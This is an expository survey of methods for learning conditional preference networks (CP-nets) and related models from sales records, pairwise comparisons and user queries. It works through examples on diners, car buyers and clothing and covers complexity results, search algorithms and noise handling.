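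A *probabilistic CP-net* describes a group by giving each row of a table a probability instead of a fixed preference. For example, a row might record that 83% of diners prefer white wine with fish. Sampling a preference for every row produces the CP-net of one imaginary diner. Bigot, Mengin and Zanuttini (2014), in *Learning Probabilistic CP-nets from Observations of Optimal Items*, learn such networks from lists of sales. If the arrows are known, each probability is a share of the relevant sales.

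The direction of the arrows is harder to learn. Suppose a restaurant has sold five dinners of fish with white wine, three of meat with red, one of fish with red and one of meat with white. Two networks reproduce these sales exactly:

- Diners choose the dish first. 60% prefer fish, 83% prefer white with fish, and 75% prefer red with meat.
- Diners choose the wine first. 60% prefer white, 83% prefer fish with white, and 75% prefer meat with red.

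On an evening when the kitchen has no fish, the first network predicts that 75% of diners order red with their meat, while the second predicts that 60% still order white. Sales records from such evenings would show which is right, and so would asking diners which wine they want with each dish, as Bigot and colleagues suggest. They also propose using the order in which a configurator presents its questions, if that order is fixed, although the arrows then partly reflect the design of the website.

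The rows of these networks are independent, so a network can't represent, for example, that the diners who want white wine with fish are mostly the same people who want it with meat. Some of its imaginary diners may therefore have combinations of tastes that no real diner has.

### Stock, prices, advertising and defaults

All these methods except Siler's can tolerate scattered sales that don't match the buyers' tastes. But if something other than taste pushes most buyers toward the same value of an attribute, that value can wrongly look like the popular one. The lopsided counts can also move the attribute to the top of an LP-tree.

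Suppose open roofs were available to only two of the ten car buyers, and both chose one over a closed roof. The tree nevertheless ranks closed roofs above open ones and treats the roof as the most important attribute. In a dated record, this problem would appear as long stretches without an open roof, followed by a cluster of them. To correct it, the dealer needs a log of what was available at each sale. A program can then compare two values using only the sales in which the buyer could have had either. Here that leaves two sales, too few to conclude much. Laing's method also needs this log, because it assumes that every option is always available.

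Price can have a similar effect. Laing describes someone who likes one sandwich better but usually buys another because it is much cheaper. A model that ranks the cheap sandwich first predicts her purchases correctly until the prices change. If sales of a value change with its price, the record should include the prices of the alternatives, and price should be an attribute in the model.

An advertised value sells better during the campaign, and its sales may fall afterwards. The shop should record which customers saw the advertisement and compare them with customers who didn't. The comparison is most reliable if the shop withholds the advertisement from some customers at random. Otherwise, it may have shown the advertisement mainly to people who already liked the product.

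Defaults are the hardest to detect, because a preselected value can sell well every month without anyone having wanted it. Suppose a website preselects the closed roof and 90% of buyers end up with one. Counting only the buyers who changed the setting would make it look as if nobody liked the closed roof, since all of them moved away from it. The website can instead preselect the open roof for a random half of visitors and record which value it preselected for each buyer. If 60% of buyers with the open roof preselected choose a closed one, the default has shifted sales by 30 percentage points. One simple explanation is that 30% of buyers keep whatever is preselected, 60% choose a closed roof either way, and 10% choose an open one either way.

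### Many buyers are not one buyer

A model learned from many people's purchases can also be wrong about every buyer. Suppose half of all buyers will only buy red cars, half will only buy blue ones, and nearly all mildly prefer a closed roof. Colour matters most to every buyer, but red and blue cars sell equally often, so colour comes last in the learned tree. The counts would look the same if every buyer had chosen the colour by tossing a coin. Repeat purchases would distinguish the two cases, because buyers who insist on a colour would keep choosing it. Few people buy cars often enough for that, so Fargier and colleagues learned from clusters of similar cars.

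For frequent purchases such as meals, a program can start with the group's model and adapt it to one person. In Bigot and colleagues' method, each new choice a person makes moves the relevant probabilities some way towards what she picked. In tests on 500 simulated networks for each size, with the correct arrows supplied, they report a good approximation after about 70 choices. But the step sizes in those tests make each probability equal to the share in her own choices so far, so her first choice erases the starting value. To make the group's tastes count for longer, a designer could treat them as equivalent to, say, 20 earlier choices. If 83% of the group prefer white wine with fish and she orders red with fish three times, her estimated probability of preferring white then drops to 72% instead of zero.

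Sales records also don't show buyers' second choices. If five buyers like red best, then grey, then blue, and five others like blue best, then grey, then red, the dealer sells five red cars, five blue ones and no grey ones. The tree therefore ranks grey last, even though it is everyone's second choice. If red sells out, the tree recommends blue to the five buyers who like it least. The dealer could learn about grey by recording what buyers take when their first choice is unavailable, or by asking them for a second choice when they order.

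## Learning a CP-net from recorded comparisons

A shop that logs both its stock and its sales has a record of comparisons, because each purchase is a choice of one product over the others on offer that day. Allen and colleagues imagine a sandwich vendor that makes a few kinds of sandwich each morning and has a robot deliver one to each subscriber. The robot has to choose from that day's selection based on what the subscriber picked from earlier selections.

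Most of these comparisons are between sandwiches that differ in several ways, and a CP-net leaves many such pairs undecided. A program that learns an LP-tree can count the comparisons the tree gets right. But the designer of a program that learns a CP-net must first choose whether an undecided comparison counts for the net, against it, or not at all.

### Three ways to fit a record

Lang and Mengin (2009) define three standards of fit in *The Complexity of Learning Separable Ceteris Paribus Preferences*. The diner from the earlier example has two unconditional preferences, fish over meat and white wine over red. Her CP-net therefore has no arrows, and it leaves fish with red wine and meat with white wine incomparable.

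- The net *implies* a record if it entails every comparison in it. It implies a record in which she chose fish-white over fish-red and meat-white over meat-red.
- The net is *strongly compatible* with a record if some complete ranking agrees with the net and with every comparison. Suppose she also chose fish-red over meat-white. The net doesn't entail this, but the ranking fish-white > fish-red > meat-white > meat-red agrees with the net and all three choices.
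- The net is *weakly compatible* with a record if it doesn't entail the opposite of any comparison. Suppose that on another evening she chose meat-white over fish-red. No ranking agrees with both evenings, but neither choice on its own contradicts the net.

If she ever chose meat-red over fish-red, the net would fail all three standards, because it entails the opposite.

Lang and Mengin consider implication too demanding. Their example is someone who wants both to get rich and to have beautiful weather tomorrow, but would give up the weather for the money. Her ranking has the same form as the diner's first three choices, and no CP-net implies it, even one with arrows. In the diner's case, a flipping sequence from meat-white to fish-red has to change the wine from white to red, but she prefers white with either dish. A program that required implication would therefore find no CP-net for a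 person whose preferences are consistent. In Lang and Mengin's view, a CP-net records only part of a person's preferences, so an undecided pair doesn't mean that she has no preference.

They suggest weak compatibility for records that come from several people, or from one person in different circumstances. For example, the members of a group may all like fine dinners and $50 awards but disagree about which they prefer.

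For a single person, weak compatibility can hide a mistake. Suppose a net prefers cheap laptops, long battery life and low weight, and a shopper makes two choices:

| Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|
| cheap, short battery life, heavy | expensive, long battery life, light |
| expensive, short battery life, light | cheap, long battery life, heavy |

The net doesn't rank the two laptops in either pair, so it is weakly compatible with the record. But it also ranks each rejected laptop above the same laptop with a short battery life. Combined with her choices, these rankings form a cycle through all four laptops, so the net isn't strongly compatible with the record. She chose the laptop with the short battery life both times, and a net that ranks short battery life above long is strongly compatible with both choices. Perhaps she likes something that comes with a small battery, such as a thinner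 case. A program that checked only for weak compatibility would not find the conflict that suggests this.

### How hard it is to find a net that fits

Lang and Mengin worked out how hard it is to learn CP-nets without arrows. Finding a net that implies every recorded comparison is easy, because the winner of each comparison must have the better value on every attribute where the two options differ. Each comparison therefore fixes the better value of those attributes. The program collects these values and checks that none clash.

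The other standards are harder because each comparison gives only alternatives. Lang and Mengin's example is a traveller who makes three choices between flights:

| Chosen | Rejected | At least one of these must hold |
|---|---|---|
| KLM, night, Heathrow | Aeroflot, day, Gatwick | KLM over Aeroflot; night over day; Heathrow over Gatwick |
| Aeroflot, night, Heathrow | KLM, day, Heathrow | Aeroflot over KLM; night over day |
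| KLM, day, Heathrow | KLM, night, Heathrow | day over night |

The last choice shows that she prefers day flights. The middle one then requires a preference for Aeroflot over KLM, and the top one requires a preference for Heathrow over Gatwick. So only one net without arrows is weakly compatible with the record. It is also strongly compatible, because a flat list with the airport first, then the airline, then the time of day reproduces all three choices. But no net without arrows implies the record, because implying the middle choice would require a preference for night over day, and implying the last would require the opposite.

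If she later chooses a night flight over a day flight, both on Aeroflot to Gatwick, no net without arrows fits her choices by any of the three standards. Lang and Mengin suggest that she may prefer day flights on KLM but night flights on Aeroflot. Representing this preference requires an arrow from the airline to the time of day.

The flight puzzle was easy because one choice settled an attribute. In general, deciding whether a list of conditions can all be met, when each offers several alternatives, is a *satisfiability* problem (SAT). It is NP-complete once conditions can have three alternatives. Lang and Mengin show how to turn any such list into a set of comparisons, so finding a weakly compatible net is NP-complete as well. If the options in each comparison differ on at most two attributes, each condition has at most two alternatives, and fast methods exist for that case (2-SAT). Even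 with this restriction, finding the net that contradicts the fewest comparisons remains hard.

Finding a strongly compatible net is also NP-complete, although checking a given net is quick. To check a net, the program draws an arrow for every recorded comparison and for every pair of recorded options whose order the net determines, then looks for a circle like the one among the laptops.

For nets without arrows, these results matter less in practice, because a program can try all 1,024 nets for ten two-valued attributes, or all of the roughly one million nets for twenty. Arrows make this impractical, since even five attributes allow more than 150 billion nets. They also make the conditions longer. To ensure that a net doesn't contradict a comparison, the program has to block every flipping sequence that would rank the rejected option above the chosen one, and Lang and Mengin note that there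 can be exponentially many.

### Adding one attribute at a time

Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009), in *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*, proved that learning a CP-net from comparisons is intractable even under several simplifying assumptions. They then gave an algorithm that works quickly for records of a certain kind. It aims for implication, the strictest standard, and assumes two-valued attributes. It builds the net as follows:

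1. Start with an empty net.
2. Look for an attribute whose table can be filled without any parents, and add it.
3. When no more attributes can be added this way, try one parent from among the attributes already in the net, then two, up to a fixed limit.
4. Stop when every attribute is in the net, or report failure if none of the remaining ones can be added.

New attributes take their parents only from those already in the net, so the arrows can't form a cycle. To fill a table, the program considers each comparison in which the two options differ on the attribute. A flipping sequence from the loser to the winner must change that attribute at some point, and the program requires the change to be an improvement given the parents' values in either the losing or the winning option. This gives each comparison at most two alternatives, so filling a table is a 2-SAT problem.

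Suppose a diner has made these choices:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fish-white | fish-red |
| 2 | meat-red | meat-white |
| 3 | fish-white | meat-red |
| 4 | fish-red | meat-white |

The dish differs in choices 3 and 4, and she took fish both times, so the dish needs no parents. The wine needs a parent, because choice 1 requires white over red and choice 2 requires red over white. With the dish as its parent, the wine has one row for fish and one for meat. Choice 1 puts white first in the fish row, and choice 2 puts red first in the meat row.

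Choice 3 requires at least one row to rank white over red, and the fish row does. Choice 4 requires at least one row to rank red over white, and the meat row does. The program has found the net from the first dinner example, in which the wine should match the dish.

Each attribute's conditions concern only its own table, so the program never has to change a table it has already filled. Allen and colleagues note that the program runs in polynomial time if the number of parents is limited. With ten attributes and at most two parents each, an attribute has no more than 46 possible sets of parents.

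The method that makes the program fast can also make it miss a net that entails every recorded comparison. Suppose a diner prefers fish to meat, cream sauce to plain, and white wine to red, except that she prefers red with fish in plain sauce. Her net entails that fish in cream sauce with red wine is better than meat in plain sauce with white. The flipping sequence changes the meat to fish, then the wine to red, then the sauce to cream. Switching to red is an improvement only in the middle of the sequence, when the meal is fish in plain sauce, but the program considers only the two ends. If the record also shows that she prefers white with both meat in plain sauce and fish in cream sauce, the program can't use dish and sauce as the wine's parents.

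Dimopoulos and colleagues call the cases the program can handle *transparent entailment*. They prove that the program finds a net whenever some net within the parent limit transparently entails every comparison. Allen and colleagues add, without giving the proof, that the program also succeeds whenever a net with at most one parent per attribute entails every comparison, transparently or not.

The "predictive guarantees" in the title mean that the program is *probably approximately correct*. Given enough comparisons, the net it learns will very probably entail all but a small share of future comparisons from the same source. A standard formula for programs that fit all their data gives the number needed. With four attributes, the program needs about 160 comparisons for 95% confidence that the net will entail at least 90% of future ones. With six attributes, for which Allen's tutorial slides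 give about 4 × 10^21 possible nets, it needs about 530.

The guarantee holds only if future comparisons arise in the same way as the recorded ones and the person's choices fit a CP-net transparently and without mistakes. The first condition fails if the sandwich vendor changes its range. The second fails if a diner trades one attribute off against another, even if her choices are consistent. For example, she might choose fish with red wine over meat with white, although she prefers white with both dishes.

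According to the slides, Allen extended the algorithm in 2013 from two-valued attributes to attributes with more values, and to people who are indifferent between some values. Filling a table then becomes a problem with three alternatives per condition, and no known method always solves such problems quickly.

### Records that contradict themselves

A single wrong click can make the algorithm fail. If the diner chose fish-white over fish-red on nine evenings and the reverse on one, no table satisfies all ten conditions. The sushi survey suggested that many people are at least this inconsistent.

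The simplest remedy is to satisfy as many conditions as possible. In *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*, Michael and Papageorgiou (2013) report the first empirical study of an algorithm that learns CP-nets reliably without bothering the user much. According to Allen and colleagues, Michael and Papageorgiou keep the algorithm of Dimopoulos and colleagues but suggest filling the tables with a MAX-SAT solver, a program that tries to satisfy the most conditions. The diner's table would then put white first with fish and get nine of the ten evenings right. Michael and Papageorgiou's abstract doesn't mention human participants, so "empirical" doesn't necessarily mean that they tested the method on people's choices.

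Around the same time, Liu and colleagues developed two methods, both summarised in the slides, for records in which the comparisons can go in a circle. One uses a *preference graph*, which has a point for every option and an arrow for every swap pair, pointing to the better option. The method looks for the net whose preference graph differs from the record in the fewest arrows. Liu and colleagues express this search as a set of yes-or-no decisions and solve it by *branch and bound*, which discards whole groups of answers once it shows they can't beat the best one found so far.

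The other method, in *Learning conditional preference network from noisy samples using hypothesis testing* (2013), uses a chi-squared test, a standard check of whether a pattern could easily be due to chance. Suppose a diner chose white over red in 14 of 20 comparisons with fish and 9 of 20 with meat. A difference at least this large would occur about 11% of the time if the dish had no effect on her taste in wine, so there is no reason to add an arrow at the usual 5% threshold. If she had chosen white 16 times with fish and 7 with meat, the figure would be about 0.4%, and an arrow would be justified.

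Allen and colleagues knew of no other work that learned general CP-nets passively from noisy data. They mention that Liu and colleagues also used the sushi data, but criticize that group's program for building the whole preference graph, which is exponentially larger than the net. The graph has 5,120 arrows for ten two-valued attributes and over ten million for twenty. *Online Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks from Noisy Data* (Labernia, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2017) later addressed noisy records too, with a program that updates its net as comparisons arrive.

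### Searching among tree-shaped nets

Allen and colleagues avoid the large graph by considering only nets in which every attribute has two values and at most one parent. A program can compare two options quickly in such a net, so it can score a net against the whole record without listing every option. Their program, WALK-CP-NET, starts with a random net and repeatedly makes small changes to it.

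They first needed a compact way to write a net down. An attribute without a parent has two possible tables, since either value can come first. An attribute with one parent also has only two, because its order must reverse when the parent's value changes; otherwise it wouldn't depend on the parent. One bit per attribute therefore records all the tables.

The arrows take a little more work. Allen and colleagues' example has five attributes, which can stand for a meal: soup (1), main dish (2), dessert (3), wine (4) and hot drink (5). The wine depends on the main dish, and the hot drink depends on the dessert. The program adds an extra point, number 6, and connects it to the three attributes without parents, so that everything forms a single tree. It then removes the highest-numbered point that has only one connection, writes down the number of the point it was connected to, and repeats this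 until two points are left:

| Removed | Written down |
|---|---|
| Hot drink (5) | 3 |
| Wine (4) | 2 |
| Dessert (3) | 6 |
| Main dish (2) | 6 |

The sequence 3, 2, 6, 6 is a *Prüfer code*, named after the mathematician who devised the method in 1918. Every sequence of four numbers from 1 to 6 describes exactly one tree. Any change to the code therefore produces another valid net, and the program never has to check for cycles. With twenty attributes, a whole net takes 19 numbers and 20 bits.

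Two nets are *neighbours* if their codes differ in one place. A net over *n* attributes has *n*² neighbours, which makes 100 for ten attributes and 400 for twenty. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a random net.
2. With a probability of 30%, move to a random neighbour. Otherwise, score all the neighbours and move to the best one.
3. Record a strike whenever the best neighbour is no better than the current net. Clear the strikes whenever the search finds the best net so far.
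4. After three strikes, start again from a new random net.
5. After ten starts, return the best net found.

The random moves and restarts help the program escape from nets that are better than all their neighbours but worse than some net further away. The program stops early if it finds a net that entails every comparison.

A single change to the Prüfer code can alter more than one arrow in the net, although Allen and colleagues treat it as adding or removing one. If the last number in the meal's code changes from 6 to 5, the dessert depends on the main dish, the wine on the dessert, and the soup on the hot drink, and neither of the original arrows remains. Some steps in the search are therefore closer to random jumps than to small improvements, and a program that changed one arrow at a time might search more efficiently.

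A net's score is the number of comparisons it entails minus the number it reverses, divided by the number of all comparisons, including undecided ones. A net that entails three of five comparisons, reverses one and leaves one undecided scores (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. A net that entails two and leaves three undecided also scores 0.4.

If software used the net to predict the five choices and tossed a coin for the undecided one, it would get 3.5 right on average, or 70%. In general, a score of *s* corresponds to an average accuracy of (1 + *s*)/2, so a designer can use the score to compare a CP-net with an LP-tree.

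Allen and colleagues tested the program on simulated people. They generated random tree-shaped nets with 10, 15 or 20 attributes, and used each net to produce 100 comparisons with a noise level of 4%, 8% or 16%. They ran ten trials for each of the nine combinations. Finding the best possible net was impractical in all but the smallest cases, so they compared each learned net with the one that had generated the data. In each set of trials, the learned nets entailed on average at least 75% as many comparisons as the generating nets. Allen and colleagues describe the share of comparisons that the learned nets entailed as modest.

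These records were noisier than the stated noise levels suggest. When the generating net decided a random pair, the pair always went into the record, reversed with a probability equal to the noise level. When the net left a pair undecided, the pair went in with that same probability, and its winner was chosen at random. In large domains most pairs are undecided, so pairs with random winners can make up much of the record. A ten-attribute net without arrows decides about 111 of every 1,000 pairs. At a noise level of 4%, about 36 undecided pairs would join those 111, making up a quarter of the record. With twenty attributes, such a net decides only about six pairs in 1,000, and at the same noise level 86% of the record would have random winners. Arrows increase the number of decided pairs, so the actual records were probably less noisy than this, but the effect would help to explain why the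 entailed shares were modest.

### Why agreement with the record can mean little

Allen and colleagues write that the learned nets did "remarkably well" at being consistent with the record, meaning that they contradicted few of the comparisons. They usually contradicted fewer than the nets that had generated the data did. This should worry a designer, because the generating net is the simulated person's true preference, and a learned net can contradict less of the record only by fitting some of the noise. Allen and colleagues also measured both results on the comparisons that the program had learned from, so neither shows how well the nets would predict new choices.

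Consistency is also easy to achieve, because a net that decides few pairs can contradict few of them. Suppose someone answers every question by tossing a coin, and a program picks a ten-attribute net without arrows at random. The net decides 11% of pairs and gets half of those wrong, so it is consistent with about 94% of the answers. With twenty attributes, the figure is 99.7%. A random LP-tree that includes every attribute decides every pair, so it would agree with only half of the answers.

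Here are two nets tested on the same 100 comparisons:

| | Net A | Net B |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 9 | 68 |
| Reversed | 1 | 12 |
| Undecided | 90 | 20 |
| Consistent | 99% | 88% |
| Score | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Correct predictions, with coin tosses | 54% | 78% |

Net A is more consistent with the record, and when it decides a pair it is right 90% of the time, compared with 85% for the other net. Yet it is hardly better than guessing for the sandwich robot, which has to choose something every day, because it decides so few pairs. A fair report of a learned CP-net should therefore give both the share of held-out comparisons it decides and the share of those it gets right.

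Undecided pairs matter less if the software only has to find the best option, as in a configurator. A CP-net with complete tables decides every swap pair, so if a record contains only swap pairs, any such net that contradicts none of the comparisons also entails all of them. Consistency is then a demanding test, but everyday records contain few swap pairs.

### Scoring what was chosen instead

*Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (2024) avoids undecided pairs by learning from sales instead of comparisons. Its method uses the *minimum description length* principle, which favours the model with the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

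The program describes an option by listing only the values that must be fixed to make it the net's best remaining option. In the dinner example where the wine should match the dish, fish-white needs no values because it is already the best dinner. Meat-red needs only "meat", since red is then the better wine. Fish-red needs only "red", and meat-white needs both of its values. A net that suits the customers better gives shorter descriptions of what they bought.

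The restaurant sold five dinners of fish with white wine, three of meat with red, one of fish with red and one of meat with white. With an arrow from dish to wine, the descriptions have an average length of (5×0 + 3×1 + 1×1 + 1×2)/10 = 0.6 values. A net without arrows, with fish and white wine preferred, gives an average of 0.8, because describing meat with red then takes two values instead of one. The full score also adds a penalty for every row in the tables, so an arrow improves the score only if it shortens the descriptions enough to outweigh the penalty for its extra rows. An unusual purchase only adds a longer description, so a noisy record doesn't make the program fail. An arrow from wine to dish also gives 0.6, so this method doesn't determine the arrow's direction any better than the probabilistic networks did.

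Finding the best net by this measure is NP-complete, so the program starts from one net, such as one without arrows, and adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time as long as the score improves. On the 27,088 Renault sales, in simulated purchases like those that Fargier and colleagues used to test LP-trees, a single CP-net recommended the value the buyer had chosen 84.7% of the time. Three nets, each learned from a cluster of similar cars, raised this to 88.4%. The CP-nets were more accurate than LP-trees in the same tests, which the paper attributes mainly to the LP-trees' strong assumption that the buyers' ranking is lexicographic. Bayesian networks, a standard kind of probability model, were more accurate still, but took up to a hundred times as long to make a recommendation. They also didn't finish within 72 hours on another set of Renault sales, in which the cars had 87 attributes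 instead of 48.

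## Learning a CP-net by asking questions

A program that can question a person isn't limited to the pairs in her past choices. It can ask about swap pairs, which differ in only one attribute. Suppose it asks a diner whether she wants white or red wine with fish, cream sauce and salad. Her answer fills one row of the wine table, because a CP-net without cycles ranks a swap pair directly from the table of the attribute that differs. The program can therefore use her answer without searching for a flipping sequence. She also doesn't have to weigh the wine against the dish.

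Most of the work in learning a CP-net is finding each variable's parents, because the program usually starts without the arrows. If it had them, it would need to ask only one question per row. The diner may want white wine because of the fish, because of the sauce, or with every meal, so her answer alone doesn't establish how many other meals it covers.

### Two kinds of question

Learning theorists distinguish two kinds of question, following the computer scientist Dana Angluin. In a *membership query*, the person sees two options and says whether she prefers the first. In an *equivalence query*, she sees a complete model and says whether it is right. If it isn't, she must give a counterexample, which is a pair of options the model gets wrong.

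Most people can answer a membership query about a swap pair, but an equivalence query is much harder to answer. A complete CP-net over ten two-valued attributes ranks 5,120 swap pairs, and a person who says the net is right is confirming the order of every pair. In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) consider this unreasonable to expect of a shopper. The only practical uses of equivalence queries they know of are in areas such as software verification, where another program gives the answer.

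Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, suggest collecting counterexamples by watching the person. In their example, a domestic robot lays out evening clothes for a woman who comes home late from work. It picks the clean outfit that its CP-net ranks highest. If she doesn't like it, she changes one item, and the outfits before and after the change form a swap pair that the net ranked wrongly or not at all. The robot may ask her a few questions the next morning.

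Watching her is practical, but it checks much less than a real equivalence query would. If she leaves without changing anything, the robot learns only that either this one outfit was acceptable or she was in a hurry. The net could still be wrong about thousands of other pairs of outfits.

### Finding a parent by halving

Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm starts with an empty net and repeats these steps:

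1. Wait for a correction, meaning a swap pair that the net gets wrong or doesn't rank.
2. If the net has no row for her preference, add one and store the pair as its example.
3. If the pair conflicts with an existing row, the attribute must have a parent that the net lacks. Find it by comparing the new pair with the stored example.
4. Add the arrow, and use the stored examples to split the attribute's rows by the parent's value.

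One evening, when the trousers are black, the woman changes a white shirt for a red one, so the robot adds a row that ranks red shirts above white. On another evening, only the white trousers are clean, and she changes a red shirt for a white one. Her taste in shirts must therefore depend on something else, and the robot needs only two questions to find out that it depends on the trousers.

The search in step 3 works by halving. Suppose a dinner has eight attributes, and a diner's preference for white or red wine reversed between two dinners that differ in all seven others:

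| | Starter | Main | Sauce | Side | Dessert | Hot drink | Place | Wine she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner A | soup | fish | cream | rice | cake | coffee | indoors | white |
| Dinner B | salad | meat | plain | potatoes | fruit | tea | outdoors | red |
| Question 1 | salad | meat | plain | rice | cake | coffee | indoors | red |
| Question 2 | salad | fish | cream | rice | cake | coffee | indoors | white |
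| Question 3 | salad | meat | cream | rice | cake | coffee | indoors | red |

Question 1 takes the first three values from dinner B and the rest from dinner A. She now prefers red, so the starter, the main dish or the sauce must be responsible. Question 2 is dinner A with only the starter changed, and she prefers white again, which leaves the main dish and the sauce. Question 3 differs from question 2 only in the main dish, and she prefers red, so the main dish is a parent of the wine. The sauce may be a parent too, but the program will check this only if a later correction conflicts with the table.

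With 1,000 attributes, this search takes at most ten questions, while changing one attribute at a time could take nearly a thousand. Each correction adds a row or an arrow that belongs in the net, so there can't be more corrections than rows and arrows combined. The woman's full net has six rows and two arrows, since her choice of shirt depends on whether the jacket and trousers match. The robot describes her outfits with six attributes, so it needs at most eight corrections and six questions. With 1,000 attributes, if only the same three mattered, it would still need at most eight corrections and 20 questions. For a given net, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes.

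### Why corrections alone are not enough

Koriche and Zanuttini also prove that no program can efficiently learn acyclic CP-nets from equivalence queries alone. Their proof uses preferences that depend on a small hidden set of attributes. For example, a laptop might have 1,024 possible features, including an extended warranty that a buyer wants only if ten particular other features are all present. The program has to consider about 3 × 10^23 sets of ten.

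Suppose the program guesses that some set of twenty features is enough. The buyer can correct it with a laptop that has exactly those twenty features but for which she doesn't want the warranty. Her correction rules out only the 184,756 sets of ten that lie entirely within the twenty. At that rate the program would take far too long to finish. If it can also ask about laptops of its own choosing, halving finds all ten features in at most 100 questions. Filling the 1,024 rows of the warranty table may still take many corrections.

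The proof assumes the least helpful corrections possible. A real buyer might simply name the missing feature, which neither kind of query allows for.

### Learning from questions alone

Alanazi and colleagues drop the equivalence queries and use only questions about swap pairs. Their simplest method assumes complete tables and at most one parent per attribute. For each two-valued attribute, the program asks which value the person prefers in two contexts that differ in every other attribute. A parent would have a different value in each context, which would change her answer. If her answers are the same, the attribute therefore has no parent. If they differ, the program finds the parent by binary search over the other attributes.

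For ten attributes, this takes 20 questions plus at most four for each of at most nine arrows, for a maximum of 56. There are about 2.4 trillion such nets, so any method based on yes-or-no questions needs at least 42 of them in the worst case. With four values per attribute, the program has to sort the values in four contexts instead of two, and the maximum rises to 236.

Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm for such nets would need up to 76 questions and ten corrections for ten two-valued attributes, but it also allows for pairs on which the person has no preference. When Alanazi and colleagues allow for such pairs, their program needs a question in each direction for every pair, which doubles its maximum from 56 to 112 questions. A "no preference" button would avoid most of the doubling.

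Without corrections, the number of questions no longer grows logarithmically. If a person may have no preference about some attributes, the program has to ask about every attribute to find out which ones matter to them. For the robot with 1,000 attributes, that would mean thousands of questions about features the woman never thinks about.

The assumption of one parent can also fail without the program detecting it. If the two contexts for the woman's shirt are all black and all white, her jacket and trousers match both times, so she prefers red both times. The program would wrongly conclude that she always prefers red shirts.

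To allow for more parents, Alanazi and colleagues choose the contexts so that every combination of values of any two attributes appears at least once, or of any three if the limit is three. Four contexts are enough to learn how the wine depends on up to two of three other attributes:

| Main | Sauce | Season | Wine she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| fish | cream | summer | white |
| fish | plain | winter | red |
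| meat | cream | winter | white |
| meat | plain | summer | white |

These answers come from the diner who wants red wine only with fish in plain sauce, whose net the passive algorithm of Dimopoulos and colleagues could miss. The first two rows differ in sauce and season, and so do her answers, so the program asks about fish in plain sauce in summer. She prefers red, so the sauce is a parent. That dinner differs from the last row only in the main dish, so the main dish is a parent as well. Five answers determine the whole wine table, although there are eight possible contexts.

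For ten two-valued attributes with at most two parents each, six contexts per attribute are enough, and the program needs at most 128 questions. With the same limit on parents, the maximum number of questions for Alanazi and colleagues' method grows only slightly faster than the number of attributes, while the bound for the best earlier method they cite grows with the cube of that number.

The program needs a limit on how many parents each attribute can have. Alanazi and colleagues show that if any attribute may depend on all the others, the program may have to ask about all 5,120 swap pairs, even if the person's preferences are unconditional, because any pair it skips could be the one exception.

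Alanazi and colleagues also correct an error in Koriche and Zanuttini's lower bound on the VC dimension of CP-nets, which fails when attributes can have many parents. For two-valued attributes with no limit on parents, the VC dimension is 2^*n* − 1, the same as for LP-trees with conditional preferences. Koriche and Zanuttini had used their bound to argue that their algorithm asks nearly as few questions as possible. Alanazi and colleagues repeat the comparison with the corrected value and still find the algorithm close to optimal.

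### Asking about arbitrary pairs

In *Learning CP-net preferences online from user queries*, Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith (2013) don't restrict the questions to swap pairs, an approach they think better reflects everyday decisions. They also seek a good approximation instead of the exact net. Their program first asks a general question about each attribute, such as whether a guitar buyer usually prefers red or gold, and builds a net without arrows from the answers.

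It then looks for each attribute's parents and fills in its table much as the algorithm of Dimopoulos and colleagues does, but it uses answers to its own questions about random pairs that differ on that attribute. It accepts a table once a set number of relevant answers support it. If no table fits within the limit on parents, the attribute keeps its general preference, so the program always produces a net.

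Guerin and colleagues set the limit at five parents because they conjecture that most human preferences depend on three to five other attributes. They tested the program on random CP-nets, with another program answering in place of a person. The table gives results for nets with one arrow per attribute on average, counting only pairs on which the simulated person had a preference:

| Attributes | Answers required per attribute | Predicted correctly | Predicted wrongly | Undecided |
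|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| 8 | 10 | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| 8 | 20 | 75% | 2% | 23% |
| 12 | 10 | 65% | 2% | 34% |
| 12 | 20 | 42% | 1% | 58% |

The learned nets were rarely wrong, but with more attributes they left more pairs undecided. With 12 attributes and ten answers each, a program that guessed at random on the undecided pairs would be right about 81% of the time.

Requiring more answers sometimes made the results worse. Guerin and colleagues suspect overfitting, but wrong predictions also became rarer, and the whole loss came from undecided pairs. Another explanation is that with more answers, more attributes had no table that fitted the answers, so these attributes kept their general preferences and the net had fewer arrows. The simulated people may have contributed to this, because they answered using a quick test that can report a preference where their own CP-net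 entails none, and such answers may fit no table.

The limit on parents had a similar effect. In tests on dense seven-attribute nets with up to five parents per attribute, the program predicted 90% of pairs correctly with a limit of five, 70% with four and 44% with three. Wrong predictions stayed at 2–3%. At least with this method, then, a limit that is too low mostly leaves more pairs undecided, whereas in the shirt example it produced a confident mistake.

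### Wrong and contradictory answers

Halving is efficient because every answer discards half the candidates, but this also means that one wrong answer can discard the correct candidate. If the diner had misread question 1 and answered "white", the program would have searched only among the side dish, dessert, hot drink and place. Even if she had answered every later question correctly, it would have concluded that her taste in wine depends on whether she has rice or potatoes. If she gets 2.5% of answers wrong at random, the chance that all 56 answers in an interview are right is about 24%.

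Repeating a question can catch random mistakes, but not mistakes the person makes every time. Alanazi and colleagues handle these by asking the question in neighbouring contexts instead, each differing from the original in one other attribute, and taking the majority answer. With ten attributes there are nine neighbouring contexts, and if the attribute in question has only one parent, at most one of them changes the true answer. They prove that their program still learns the exact net if no more than two answers in any group of nine are wrong. But each question becomes nine, so the interview grows from 56 questions to 504.

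Missing answers add fewer questions, because the program needs the extra ones only where she didn't reply. It can tolerate up to six missing answers in each group of nine.

Learning an approximate net can take fewer noisy answers than learning an exact one. Labernia and colleagues describe their 2017 program as the first to learn CP-nets online despite noise. It learns from a group of users' swap comparisons and treats each user's departures from the group's shared preferences as noise. According to Alanazi and colleagues, Labernia's team proved that the learned net comes close to the shared one. Labernia's team also tested the program on synthetic and real data.

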